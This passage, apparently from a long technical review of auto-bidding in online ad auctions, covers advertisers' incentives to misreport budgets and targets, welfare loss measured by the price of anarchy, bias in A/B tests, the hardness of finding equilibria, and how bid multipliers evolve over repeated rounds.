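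The paper extends this condition to targets, but its proof covers only the budget equation, and the condition isn't sufficient for targets. Suppose advertiser 2 values every query at $1 and will pay up to $1 per dollar of value, while advertiser 1's values are spread evenly from $1 to $2. If advertiser 1 reports a target of 68 cents per dollar of value, there is an equilibrium in which it wins 84% of the queries. If it reports 67.5 cents, it wins 91% in the corresponding equilibrium, and its cost is still within its true target.

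These perverse equilibria are unstable. Suppose both agents raise their multipliers when they are under their limits and lower them when they are over, in proportion to the gap and at the same speed. If the threshold starts slightly too high, advertiser 1's agent is over its limit relative to its rival's, so it cuts its bids, and the threshold rises further from the equilibrium. Alimohammadi and colleagues also prove that, for the same budgets, there is always another equilibrium in which a larger budget wins more. Their theorem shows that honesty is not always best, but with two advertisers, an agent that adjusts in this way would rarely reach an equilibrium where lying helps the advertiser.

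### Risk-averse and optimistic advertisers

An advertiser can't choose which equilibrium the agents reach, so whether it prefers to report truthfully or lie depends on which one it expects. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* replaces the strict definition of incentive compatibility with two milder ones. A risk-averse advertiser compares the worst equilibrium after a truthful report with the worst one after a lie, while an optimistic advertiser compares the best equilibrium in each case. The paper considers only lies that understate the target, since overstating it could violate the advertiser's true limit.

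Second-price auctions meet both definitions for advertisers with targets. This holds for any number of advertisers if agents can bid any amount on each query. If agents must bid uniformly, the proof covers only two advertisers.

In an example from Alimohammadi and colleagues, an advertiser can win more by reporting a stricter spending limit than its true one. Advertiser 1 values three queries at $40, $30 and $20, and advertiser 2 values them at $10, $13 and $100. Their true limits are 60 and 70 cents of spending per dollar of value, respectively. If both report honestly, there is an equilibrium with bid multipliers of 1 and 2.38 in which advertiser 1 wins only the first query. If advertiser 1 instead reports 40 cents, there is an equilibrium with multipliers of 1.6 and 1.2 in which it wins the first two queries, worth $70, for $27.60.

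By the strict definition, advertiser 1 gains from the lie. But whether it lies or not, there is also an equilibrium with multipliers of 0.7 and 3 in which it wins nothing. Alimohammadi and colleagues exclude this equilibrium by assuming multipliers of at least 1, while the newer paper requires only that an agent bid at least the target rate. A risk-averse advertiser expects to win nothing either way, so it has no reason to lie.

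This is weak support for honesty, which is no worse than lying partly because the worst case is so bad under both. The general proof constructs the worst case after a lie by letting some agents place infinitely high bids. In a second-price auction, such bids cost the winner nothing extra and stop anyone else from competing, but no real agent would place them. The optimistic result is more useful because it means that understating the target never leads to a better outcome than the best one available to an honest advertiser.

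Neither result covers budgets. In the four-query example, if agents don't bid above value, a risk-averse advertiser gains $30 of value by reporting $10 instead of $20, while an optimistic one gains nothing.

### Chain reactions in larger markets

With more than two advertisers, an advertiser can still gain value by lowering its target, even after the agents adjust. Li and Tang simulated a randomly generated second-price market with five bidders and ten goods, in which each agent repeatedly raised or lowered its multiplier to meet its target. When one advertiser cut its target CPA by 5%, a chain of responses by the agents left it with more value than before.

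1. The advertiser's agent was now above its target, so it lowered its bids. It shared one good with a second agent.
2. The second agent could not afford the whole of that good, so it lowered its bids too, and a third agent followed for the same reason.
3. A fourth agent, whose prices depended on those three, now paid less. It had room under its target and raised its bids.
4. This raised costs for the second and third agents, which had to give up their least profitable purchases. The third gave up part of another good to the second. To stay within its target, the second gave up part of the shared good to the advertiser that had started it all.

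Li and Tang report that cases where an advertiser gains by misreporting are not hard to find in both synthetic markets and markets built from real bidding data, though they are not frequent. They also prove that even finding an equilibrium of such a market is computationally hard, so an advertiser can't expect to work out in advance whether a lower target would help.

The same reports can lead to very different equilibria, and which one the agents reach may matter more than misreporting. Suppose two advertisers each allow their agents to spend up to $1 per dollar of value. One values two goods at $2 and $1, and the other values them at $1 and $2. If both agents bid twice their advertiser's values, each wins the good its advertiser values more. But if one agent bids three times its advertiser's values and the other bids exactly its advertiser's values, the first wins both goods for $3, exactly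 its limit, and the second wins nothing.

Li and Tang measured how much a bidder's value varies between equilibria in simulated markets with 10 bidders and 14 goods. For more than half of the bidders, the worst equilibrium gave at least 20% less value than the best, and for more than a quarter, at least 80% less. The gaps were smaller in markets with 50 bidders and more goods, and widest when the bidders' values for each good were either very similar or very different. This qualifies the advice that honesty is safe under intense competition, because an advertiser with little reason to lie can still face a very uncertain result.

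In a larger test, the researchers used data from a big advertising platform, with about 86,000 bidders and 3.1 million goods, to simulate how the agents would respond to a changed target. They picked 60 bidders of different sizes and changed each one's target CPA by 2% or 4% in either direction. With a 4% change, a quarter of the bidders gained or lost more than 15% of their value. The largest gain was 45% and the largest loss 46%. In a few cases, a bidder gained by cutting its target by 2%. When the researchers instead changed every bidder's target by 1% at random, the platform's total revenue varied by only 0.15%, so a platform that watches its own revenue might not notice how much its customers' results are changing.

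According to Li and Tang, a simple remedy for advertisers is to run many copies of the same campaign so that good and bad luck average out. Platforms dislike this because it burdens their systems, and some limit the number of campaigns per advertiser.

### Why experiments mislead

An advertiser or platform that can't calculate the effect of a change might test it, usually with an A/B test, which applies the change to a random part of the market and compares the results with the rest. The comparison is valid only if the two parts don't affect each other, but auto-bidders connect them.

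In one of Li and Tang's simulations on real bidding data, a platform tested a bonus of 5% of value by adding it to bids in some auctions and not in others. The test indicated a revenue loss of more than 1%, but the bonus hardly changed revenue when applied to all auctions. Each advertiser had a single agent for both groups, which balanced its average cost over all its auctions. Such an agent can overspend in one group and make up for it in the other, which it could not do if the platform applied the change everywhere.

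Tests that split the advertisers can be even more misleading. Li and Tang simulated 200 bidders whose agents used PID controllers, and gave half of the agents a new setting. In one case, the test showed a 13.5% increase in revenue from the new setting, but revenue fell by 0.3% when all bidders used it. The agents with the new setting had won auctions from the others, which they could no longer do once everyone had it.

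For tests that split auctions, the researchers suggest giving each advertiser a separate agent in each group. For tests that split advertisers, they add a bonus to one group's bids so that each group wins its proportional share of auctions. With this correction, the test that had shown a 13.5% gain showed a 0.24% loss. The problem also arises in first-price auctions when a test splits advertisers, because the two groups still compete for the same goods.

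An advertiser that tests a lower target on half its campaigns faces a similar difficulty if those campaigns compete with the other half or if both halves face the same rivals. Google argued in the antitrust case that advertisers can find good bids by experiment, but this depends on the experiments measuring the right thing.

### Advertisers with no true budget to report

An advertiser that simply wants profit has no true spending limit to report, so it must choose a budget strategically. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, analyse this choice for first-price auctions with uniform bidding. In their model, advertisers may value each extra click less than the last and may grow more reluctant to spend as their spending rises. Each can give its agent only a budget and a maximum bid.

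Suppose two advertisers want the same kind of impression, and each reports a budget with no maximum bid. The agents spend both budgets in full and split the impressions in proportion to them. If one advertiser reports $1, the other needs to report $9 to get 90% of the impressions and $99 to get 99%. These diminishing returns discourage advertisers from reporting large budgets.

If the day's impressions are worth $300 in total to one advertiser and $100 to the other, and both want to maximise profit, the budgets settle at $56.25 and $18.75. The first advertiser gets three-quarters of the impressions. Total value is $250 out of a possible $300. The seller receives $75, compared with the $100 it would have received from honest bidders in a second-price auction.

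Feng and colleagues prove limits on how bad such outcomes can be. They measure liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to what it is willing and able to pay. In a Nash equilibrium without randomness, liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible, and in some markets exactly half. If advertisers randomise, or don't know each other's preferences, the guarantee is a quarter. This second guarantee matters because an equilibrium without randomness doesn't always exist.

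The guarantees still hold if advertisers can report only a budget, but if they can report only a maximum bid, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. Without a budget to protect them from an unexpectedly large bill, uncertain advertisers may bid too cautiously. A profit maximiser using these agents therefore normally sets a budget below what it would be prepared to spend, and the resulting loss to the market is bounded.

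### Sellers who can change the rules

Everything so far assumes that the seller keeps to its announced auction. An advertiser that doubts this has a reason to give its agent an average-cost target, even if it cares only about profit. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) compares such a target, the target CPA, with a marginal bid, a maximum price for each conversion. In their model, the seller announces a second-price auction, sees what advertisers enter, and can then raise its reserve price, the least it will accept.

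In the earlier example, ten conversions are available at each of five prices, and a conversion is worth $6 to the advertiser. If the prices are minimums set by the websites that show the ads, and there are no rivals, an advertiser with a marginal bid of $6 expects to buy 30 conversions for $120 and earn a profit of $60. But once the seller sees the bid, it can raise the reserve price to $6 and collect $180 for the same conversions, which leaves the advertiser with no profit. If the advertiser foresees this, it does best by bidding less, which earns it $40.

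With a $4 target, the agent buys the same 30 conversions for $120. The seller now receives $4 per conversion whatever reserve price it sets, so it earns more only by selling more conversions. With a higher reserve price, the agent would reach its target with fewer conversions. The seller therefore has no reason to change the rules, and the advertiser keeps its $60.

If the seller can commit to its rules, the two formats give the same result, because the advertiser can pick the target that produces the bid it wants. Mehta and Perlroth show that, with several bidders, an advertiser who distrusts the seller still prefers a target if the seller can set a separate reserve price for each query and bidder. They also show that unfounded distrust can cost an honest seller an arbitrarily large share of its revenue.

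The model has only one round. Mehta and Perlroth, who both work at Google, point out that in practice advertisers can monitor results over time and outside auditors check how auctions run, so advertisers have less reason for distrust. A more serious gap is that the model lets the seller change the auction but not the agent. A target protects the advertiser only if the agent keeps buying as many conversions as the target allows. The model excludes changes like Google's of August 2026, which altered its agents and not the auction.

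### Auctions designed for honest limits

Some researchers have designed auctions that take budgets and targets as the bids. They assume that the platform already knows each impression's value to each advertiser from its prediction models, so only the budgets and targets are private.

Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising*, work out what an auction needs to encourage truthful reporting. An advertiser that reports a larger budget must never win less, and if it wins more, it must pay more than its original budget. Similar rules hold for the return it requires. An advertiser then has no reason to exaggerate, because anything extra it won would break its true limit. If it understates its limits, it wins the same or less.

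Their auction ranks advertisers for each impression by value times a score that falls as the required return rises. For each provisional winner, it then calculates a threshold, which is the highest return the advertiser could have required and still won enough to use up its budget. If the advertiser's required return is below that threshold, it keeps only the impressions it would have won at the threshold and pays its whole budget. Otherwise, it keeps everything it won and pays as much as its required return allows.

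The impressions that winners lose in this way can go unsold. In simulations with made-up values, the auction still generally earned over 90% of the revenue of an ideal benchmark that ignored incentives. It also earned more than ordinary first-price and second-price auctions in which advertisers misreported. But scores tuned to one supply of impressions did poorly at other supply levels.

*Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (Liu, Shen and Wang, 2026) proposes a simpler design that returns to the first-price auction. The platform sets a price for each impression at which total demand equals supply. Return targets complicate this, because an advertiser with a target wants all of an impression at one price and none of it at a slightly higher one. If two advertisers drop out at the same price, no price balances demand and supply, so the platform divides the impression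 between them.

The resulting allocation is the same as in first-price auctions with uniform bidding. Liu and colleagues prove that each advertiser does best by reporting both its budget and its target honestly. The seller gets at least half the revenue that any auction could collect within the advertisers' limits, even one that knew those limits in advance. They also give a learning rule that requires each agent to know only whether it won. If all agents use it, each one's shortfall over N auctions grows roughly like √N. According to *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Wang and colleagues have designed a variant of the first-price auction that is auto-bidding incentive compatible with several ad positions.

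In both of these designs, an advertiser that wins anything ends up spending either its whole budget or as much as its target allows. This is fine for a value maximiser, but a company that wants profit would have reason to report a tighter target than its real one. The designs also don't address misreported conversions. The platform's estimates of value depend partly on the conversions that advertisers report, and an auction that treats values as known gives advertisers no incentive to report them accurately.

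*Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions for the sale of a single item. Its bidders maximise profit but refuse any deal that returns too little per dollar, and both their value and their required return are private. A bidder with a value of $3 that wants $1.50 back for every dollar can pay at most $2. In any truthful auction that doesn't choose the winner by chance, essentially only this $2 cap matters, because any price below it is also profitable. The seller can come as close as it likes to the best revenue such auctions allow by running a standard revenue-maximising auction on the caps, with a small increment added to the prices. But an auto-bidder can offset an expensive click with a cheap one, so its limit isn't a fixed cap on each item.

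## How much value is lost when auto-bidders compete?

Competition between auto-bidders can waste as much as half of the value that a set of ads could create. In a second-price auction, it can't waste more than half if no agent bids below its target rate. Both limits are theorems about a model. In simulations with synthetic data, the loss ranges from almost nothing to about 7%, depending on the auction format.

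Value is lost because an agent with room under its average-cost target can overpay for an ad that is worth far more to another advertiser.

### Measuring the loss

Theorists usually measure the loss at an auto-bidding equilibrium. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, restate Li and Tang's definition for second-price auctions and agents with a target. Each agent bids the same multiple of T·v on every query. The multiplier can be anywhere from 1, which means bidding the target rate itself, up to some high cap. The agents are in equilibrium if:

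1. only agents with the highest bid win a query, and tied agents may share it;
2. winners pay the second-highest bid;
3. every query sells in full;
4. no agent pays more in total than T times the value it wins;
5. every agent pays exactly that much, unless its multiplier has reached the cap.

Without the cap, an agent with money to spare would raise its bids forever, and some markets would have no equilibrium if queries could not be shared.

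The usual measure of value is liquid welfare. An advertiser with budget B and target T that wins value V contributes the smaller of B and T·V, and liquid welfare is the sum of these contributions. No seller could collect more than this total without exceeding some advertiser's budget or target. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, revenue equals liquid welfare when every agent has reached one of these limits.

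Liquid welfare measures how well a market matches ads with the advertisers willing to spend the most on them. It doesn't track advertisers' profit, or even their sales. In the earlier example with a $6 target and a $120 budget, an advertiser with 30 conversions counts for $120, because its budget is smaller than 30 × $6. If its agent spends the same $120 on only 20 conversions, as it might under Google's target tracking, the advertiser still counts for $120.

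The price of anarchy is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 1 means that no equilibrium loses any liquid welfare, and 2 means that the worst equilibrium loses half. Some papers report the inverse, so 0.5 in those papers is the same as 2.

### Two queries, half the value

Suppose two advertisers compete for two queries in second-price auctions. Each has a target of T = 1, so it will pay up to $1 per dollar of value, and neither has a budget limit. The example follows one in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021).

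| Value of | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser A | $1 | $0.01 |
| Advertiser B | $0 | $1 |

The best allocation gives query 1 to A and query 2 to B, for a total of $2. But B doesn't want query 1, so A's agent gets it for nothing. A's target then lets the agent spend another dollar. With a multiplier of 150, it bids $1.50 for query 2, beats B's bid of $1 and pays $1. A has paid $1 for $1.01 of value, which meets its target. B's agent could win query 2 back only by paying $1.50, which is more than its target allows. The total is $1.01 instead of $2, and the ratio of the best total to this one approaches 2 as A's value for query 2 shrinks towards zero.

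This market has no better equilibrium if the cap on multipliers is above 100. If B won query 2, A's agent would spend nothing, so by the fifth condition its multiplier would be at the cap. A's bid for query 2 would then be more than $1, and B would have to pay that much.

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that no second-price market can do worse than this. Their argument for agents with targets goes as follows.

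When a query goes to the wrong advertiser, the agent of the advertiser that values it most still bids at least T·v, so the winner pays at least that much. For each query, the value won plus the price paid is therefore at least the highest value that any advertiser places on it. Summed over all queries, welfare plus revenue is at least the best possible welfare. No agent pays more than its target allows, so revenue is at most welfare, and welfare is therefore at least half the best possible. In the example, welfare is $1.01 and revenue is $1, which add up to just over the best possible welfare of $2.

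Budgets don't change the bound. An agent that has spent its whole budget may have bid less than the target rate, but its advertiser already contributes that full budget to the total, which is the most it can contribute.

The proof assumes that agents with money left bid at least the target rate. This is safe in second-price auctions, where bidding less never helps such an agent. Without this assumption, the loss has no limit. The proof doesn't assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium, so the bound also covers markets whose bids never settle.

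### Why smarter agents can create less value

In first-price auctions, agents that must bid uniformly and have only a target do best by bidding exactly the target rate. The advertiser with the highest value then wins each query, so no value is lost and the price of anarchy is 1.

In the two-query example, A then wins query 1 for $1 and B wins query 2 for $1. But suppose the agents can bid separately on each query. A's agent cuts its bid for query 1, where it has no competition, to almost nothing and uses the money it saves to bid slightly more than $1 for query 2. B can't afford to match that bid, so A wins both queries. A's agent has done better for its advertiser, but total value has fallen from $2 to $1.01 and the seller's revenue from $2 to about $1.

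Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022) prove in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* that, with free bidding, the price of anarchy of first-price auctions is exactly 2 for agents that don't randomise. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to agents that do. An agent can always bid its full value on every query without breaking its target, so its actual bids must win at least as much value as that would. Any query it would lose even at full value sells for more than it is worth to that agent's advertiser. Welfare plus revenue is therefore again at least the best possible welfare.

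Real agents use something between one multiplier for all queries and a separate bid for each. In *Autobidder's Dilemma*, Deng, Mao and colleagues divide the queries into slices, such as types of search, and each agent chooses one multiplier per slice. Splitting a slice into smaller ones never improves the efficiency guarantee they prove, and can weaken it. They compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gains from finer control if the others' bids stay the same, but the market as a whole can lose.

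The loss depends on how evenly the advertisers' most valued queries are spread over the slices. If both queries in the example belong to one slice, A's agent can't bid high for query 2 without also paying a high price for query 1, which uses up the money it would have saved. If each query is its own slice, the agent can bid high for query 2 without paying more for query 1. Deng and colleagues conclude that a platform could reduce waste by creating slices in which several advertisers have a similar share of the value. They say the same applies to advertisers that buy through several channels.

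Uniform first-price bidding makes it best for advertisers to be truthful and wastes no value when they have only targets, but it can be very wasteful when they have budgets. The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues reports that when each query must go to a single advertiser, the loss factor under uniform first-price bidding can grow in proportion to the number of bidders, while under free bidding it stays at 2. The loss can be large because a slightly higher multiplier may win a uniform bidder many queries at once, and if it can't pay for all of them, it has to go without any of them.

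Less value is lost when the bidders are profit maximisers with budgets. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, find a price of anarchy of about 2.19 in first-price auctions, with or without uniform bidding. If the bidders don't bid above their values, it is 2 in second-price auctions and about 2.58 in generalised second-price auctions. These bounds cover all coarse correlated equilibria, so they also apply to the long-run play of no-regret agents.

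### How the formats compare

The table collects results for agents with targets and no budgets. "Free" means that an agent can choose a separate bid for each query.

| Auction | Bidders | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Profit maximisers only | 1 |
| Second-price | Value maximisers, or a mix of both | 2 |
| First-price | Profit maximisers only | About 1.16 |
| First-price | Value maximisers, uniform bids | 1 |
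| First-price | Value maximisers, free bids | 2 |
| First-price | A mix of both, free bids | About 2.19 |
| Generalised second-price | Value maximisers, uniform bids | 2 |
| Generalised second-price | Value maximisers, free bids | No limit |
| Randomised truthful | Two value maximisers | At most about 1.90 |
| Randomised first-price | Two value maximisers | At most 1.8 |
| Second-price with boosts of c times value | Value maximisers | (c + 2)/(c + 1) |
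| Second-price with reserves of at least γ times value | Value maximisers | At most 2 − γ |

A mixed market can do worse in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions because profit maximisers bid less than their value when they pay their own bid. A value maximiser with money to spare can then win a query for less than it was worth to the profit maximiser. Payments no longer cover the lost value, so the argument behind the factor of 2 fails. In a second-price auction, profit maximisers bid their full value, so the argument works.

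Randomised auctions sometimes give the slot to the lower bidder. In the randomised first-price auction of Liaw and colleagues, a bid is certain to win only if it is more than α times the other bid. If α were 4, an agent that bid twice as much as its rival would win three times out of four. In the two-query example, A's agent would have to bid $4 to be sure of winning query 2, and it would then pay $4, far more than it saved on query 1.

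*Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (Mehta, 2022) had earlier introduced a truthful auction of this kind, with a price of anarchy of about 1.90 for two bidders. But the advantage of randomness shrinks as bidders are added. Liaw and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at least 1.71 with ten bidders and 1.96 with a hundred, for any auction that treats all bidders alike and uses only their bids. They also prove that no deterministic auction that always picks the highest bidder can get below 2, even with two bidders. Nobody has yet found a randomised auction that stays below 2 for every fixed number of bidders.

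An auction can lose less value if it knows the advertisers' values as well as their bids. Deng and colleagues add a boost of c times the value to each bid when ranking the ads, and subtract the winner's boost from its price. With c = 1, B's score for query 2 is $2, so A would have to pay $1.99 to win it, which it can't afford. If query 1 were worth $2 to A, A could afford query 2, and the market would create $2.01 of value instead of $3. This is the worst case for c = 1, a ratio of 1.5. Larger boosts bring the ratio closer to 1, but they also lower the price, so revenue approaches zero.

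Reserve prices based on value limit how much an agent can save. If the reserve is always at least 90% of the advertiser's value and never exceeds it, A pays at least 90 cents for query 1 and has at most 11 cents to spare. The price of anarchy then falls to at most 1.1, or to about 1.05 if the seller also adds boosts.

These methods require value predictions, which a platform already has if it runs both the agents and the auction. An auction that receives bids from outside agents may lack them, so Liaw and colleagues leave them out of their model.

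### How large the loss is in a simulated market

The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium of the worst possible market. To study less extreme markets, Deng, Mao and colleagues simulated about 4.5 trillion auctions in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023). They call the study empirical, but the data are synthetic.

In each of 100 runs, the researchers created 100 advertisers and a million queries, each with randomly drawn characteristics. An advertiser's value for a query depended on how well the two matched. Up to 15 of the best-matched advertisers competed for each query's four ad positions. The agents adjusted their multipliers over 25 rounds to meet their targets. The researchers tested uniform bidding and three increasingly fine ways of dividing the queries into slices, with one multiplier per slice.

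The table shows how far average welfare fell short of welfare in first-price auctions with uniform bids, which in theory maximize welfare. The shortfalls are calculated from the average differences the study reports.

| Auction | Average multiplier, uniform bids | Shortfall, uniform bids | Shortfall, finest slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Generalised second-price | 2.63 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
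| VCG | 3.66 | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Welfare falls when agents use different multipliers, because an agent with a multiplier of 4 can outbid one with a multiplier of 2 for a query that is worth more to the second agent's advertiser. In the simulation, formats with higher average multipliers lost more value.

In the first-price auction, the welfare loss grew with each finer division, from 0.2% to 0.6% to 1.0%, as the theory of slices predicts. The platform's profit, which is payments minus an estimated cost to users of seeing the ads, fell by 1.3% at the finest level. Finer slices changed nothing under VCG, because a single multiplier is already optimal in a truthful auction. In the generalised second-price auction, finer slices cut welfare by 0.35% but raised profit by 0.5%. The researchers take opposite movements like these as a sign that some agents had not quite met their targets, so those two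 figures are less certain than the others.

The simulated loss of 7% is far below the 50% that theory allows, partly because of how the simulation was set up. The worst case requires an advertiser with no competition for a valuable query and enough money left over to take a query it hardly wants. Both conditions are less likely when each auction has up to 15 well-matched advertisers, as in the simulation. Large search platforms also filter out ads that don't fit the query, so the same reasoning probably applies to them. However, a narrow market with one dominant advertiser could come closer to the worst case.

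The exact percentages depend on how the researchers drew their data. They avoided making the advertisers too similar, because similar agents settle on similar multipliers and lose almost nothing. They also assumed the platform's predictions were perfectly accurate. The 7% is therefore not an estimate for Google or Meta.

The simulation also shows why the price of anarchy is a poor guide to choosing a format. With free bidding, the generalised second-price auction has no worst-case limit and VCG has a limit of 2, yet VCG did worse in every comparison. A worst-case bound is still useful because it holds whatever the advertisers' values are, so a platform can rely on it without data about its market. But it holds only for the measure of welfare it was proved for. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, if welfare also subtracts the cost to users of seeing ads, VCG can lose almost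 all of it unless the seller sets suitable reserve prices.

### Finding an equilibrium, and finding a good one

An auto-bidding equilibrium always exists, but Li and Tang show that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. No known method is fast for every such game. An exact equilibrium may also involve irrational multipliers, which a computer can only approximate.

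Since equilibria of the same market can differ widely, a platform might want to steer its agents towards a good one. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a second-price market has any equilibrium whose welfare exceeds half of the best possible by some fixed margin, however small. Unless P = NP, no fast method can answer that question for every market, so none can guarantee more than the half that every equilibrium already achieves without the platform's help.

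The proof turns a logic puzzle into an ad market. In the puzzle, every point in a network needs a label, and every link allows only certain pairs of labels. Agents' multipliers represent the labels, with a multiplier at the cap meaning that a point has a particular label and one near 1 meaning that it doesn't. For each link, the market contains a version of the two-query example. If the labels fit the link, A has to pay a high price for query 1, has nothing left over and leaves query 2 to B, for a total of about $2. If they don't fit, A gets query 1 for almost nothing and also takes query 2, for a total of about $1. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some labelling fits every link from puzzles in which every labelling fits only a tiny share of links, so it is also NP-hard to distinguish markets with an equilibrium that achieves almost all the possible value from markets where every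 equilibrium loses almost half of it.

In these markets, it is easy to find an equilibrium but hard to find a good one. The result is stronger for revenue, where even getting within a factor of the best equilibrium that grows slowly with the size of the market is NP-hard. Knowing the values approximately doesn't remove the difficulty, because even with reserve prices at 90% of value, getting within about 5% of the best equilibrium's welfare is NP-hard.

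These are also worst cases, which the proof builds from carefully designed sets of agents with extreme values. The theorem rules out a method guaranteed to work on every market, but a platform might still do well with one that works on ordinary markets and fails on these.

### Retailers that advertise several products

Most of this theory assumes that each advertiser shows one ad per query, but a shop on Amazon or Google Shopping may want to show several products at once. Suppose one shop bids $10 and $8 a click for two phones, and a rival bids $15 and $6 for two others. With three slots, the rival's $15 bid wins the first and the shop's two bids win the second and third. Under the usual version of the generalised second-price rule, an advertiser's own bids can't raise its prices. The shop therefore pays $6 a click for both phones, and its $8 bid doesn't affect what it pays for the phone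 it bid $10 on.

Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, prove that sponsored shopping markets always have an equilibrium when agents bid uniformly to meet a target. The price of anarchy is exactly 2 under both the generalised second-price rule and VCG. Their proof again shows that welfare plus revenue is at least the best possible welfare. This is harder to show here because several allocations can be equally good but have different payments, so they have to choose the right one for the comparison.

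Hansen, Li and Nie (2026), in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping*, show that finding an equilibrium in these markets is PPAD-hard even within a single auction. It stays hard when the auction shows every product and all positions get the same number of clicks, so that the ranking doesn't affect anyone's value and all the difficulty comes from how it sets prices. Even very rough approximations, in which agents can leave most of their allowed spending unused, are hard to find. By contrast, researchers have found a fast method for ordinary second-price auctions with budgets when the number of auctions is small and fixed.

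### What the platform earns

A platform may care more about revenue than about welfare. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) studies a platform that sells to advertisers with budgets, knows their values, and can split each type of impression between them. If the platform could charge each advertiser a different price, it could easily calculate the most profitable allocation.

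Suppose one advertiser values a block of impressions at $10 and has a budget of $6, and another values it at $4 and has a budget of $4. The platform would sell 60% of the block to the first for $6 and 40% to the second for $1.60, earning $7.60. But the first advertiser would pay two and a half times as much per impression as the second. If the platform must charge everyone the same price, the most it can earn is $6, by selling the whole block to the first advertiser.

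Unless P = NP, no fast method can always come arbitrarily close to the best single price for each type of impression in large markets. Uniform first-price bidding within budgets leads to one equilibrium, which a computer can find quickly. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this equilibrium earns the platform at least half of what it could earn with individual prices. No method that uses single prices can guarantee more than half. In the example, the equilibrium earns $6, the same as the best single price and 79% of the maximum.

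If campaigns start and end on different days and the platform recalculates the equilibrium each day without knowing which campaigns will come next, the guarantee falls to a quarter. All these results take the reported values and budgets as given, so they don't cover advertisers that understate a budget to get a better price.

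## Do markets of auto-bidders settle down?

Markets of auto-bidders do not always settle down. In a standard model of second-price auctions, two agents with average-cost targets always reach steady bids, but three can push each other's bids up and down forever. Larger markets can, in theory, become chaotic. The examples of cycles and chaos are artificial to varying degrees. Other theorems guarantee that the market still creates at least half of the best possible value even when bids never settle.

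The price of anarchy describes equilibria, so whether it describes a real market depends partly on whether the agents reach one.

### Raising and lowering the multiplier

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, study the simplest way for an agent to adjust its bids to meet a target. Let m_i be agent i's multiplier, with 1 meaning that it bids exactly the target rate. Its slack, U_i, is the amount that its target allows for what it has won, minus what it has paid. The multiplier then follows

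dm_i/dt = U_i(m),

where m stands for the multipliers of all the agents, since rivals' bids affect what agent i wins and pays. An agent with money to spare raises its bids, and an agent that is over its target lowers them, much as a PID controller does.

Under this rule, an agent's total slack up to time t equals the change in its multiplier since the start. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 10, the agent's average overspending up to time t is at most 10/t. The agent therefore meets its target in the long run even if its bids never stop changing.

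In the model, the same items sell repeatedly and the agents know their values exactly. Only the bids change, so any instability comes from the agents.

### Two agents, step by step

In the earlier market, advertiser A values two items at $2 and $1, advertiser B values them at $1 and $2, and both allow their agents to spend $1 per dollar of value. As long as each agent wins the item its advertiser values more, A's agent pays B's bid for item 1, which is m_B dollars, and has slack of 2 − m_B dollars. Likewise, B's agent has slack of 2 − m_A dollars. If both multipliers are exactly 2, neither agent has any slack and nothing changes.

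The table starts with A's agent slightly ahead. In each round, both agents add half of their slack to their multipliers.

| Round | A's multiplier | B's multiplier | A wins | A's slack | B's slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Item 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.40 | Item 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.55 | Item 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 1.55 | Item 1 | 0.45 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 2.45 | 1.44 | Item 1 | 0.56 | −0.45 |
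| 6 | 2.73 | 1.21 | Both | −0.64 | 0 |
| 7 | 2.41 | 1.21 | Item 1 | 0.79 | −0.41 |
| 8 | 2.81 | 1.01 | Both | −0.02 | 0 |

When one agent bids more, its rival pays more and has to cut its bids, which makes the first agent's own item cheaper. The gap between their multipliers therefore grows by half in each of the first five rounds. By round 8, A's agent wins both items, worth $3 to A, for about $3. The market creates $3 of value instead of the $4 possible if each advertiser won its favourite item.

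If B's agent had started ahead, it would have ended up with both items. Paes Leme and colleagues find that even a slight deviation from equal multipliers leads to one of these two lopsided outcomes instead of the balanced equilibrium.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two agents always settle at some equilibrium, however many items there are, provided that their multipliers stay bounded and each item is small enough for slack to change smoothly. Above a multiplier of 1, any extra item costs an agent more than its target rate, so raising its own multiplier always reduces its slack. As a result, any region of starting points shrinks as the agents adjust. The two multipliers therefore can't move in a closed loop, because the area inside the loop would have to stay the same. The argument fails with three multipliers, because a loop in three dimensions doesn't enclose a region.

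### Three agents in a ring

Three agents can cycle if each one sets the price that the next one pays.

| Value of | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser A | $2 | $1 | $0 |
| Advertiser B | $0 | $2 | $1 |
| Advertiser C | $1 | $0 | $2 |

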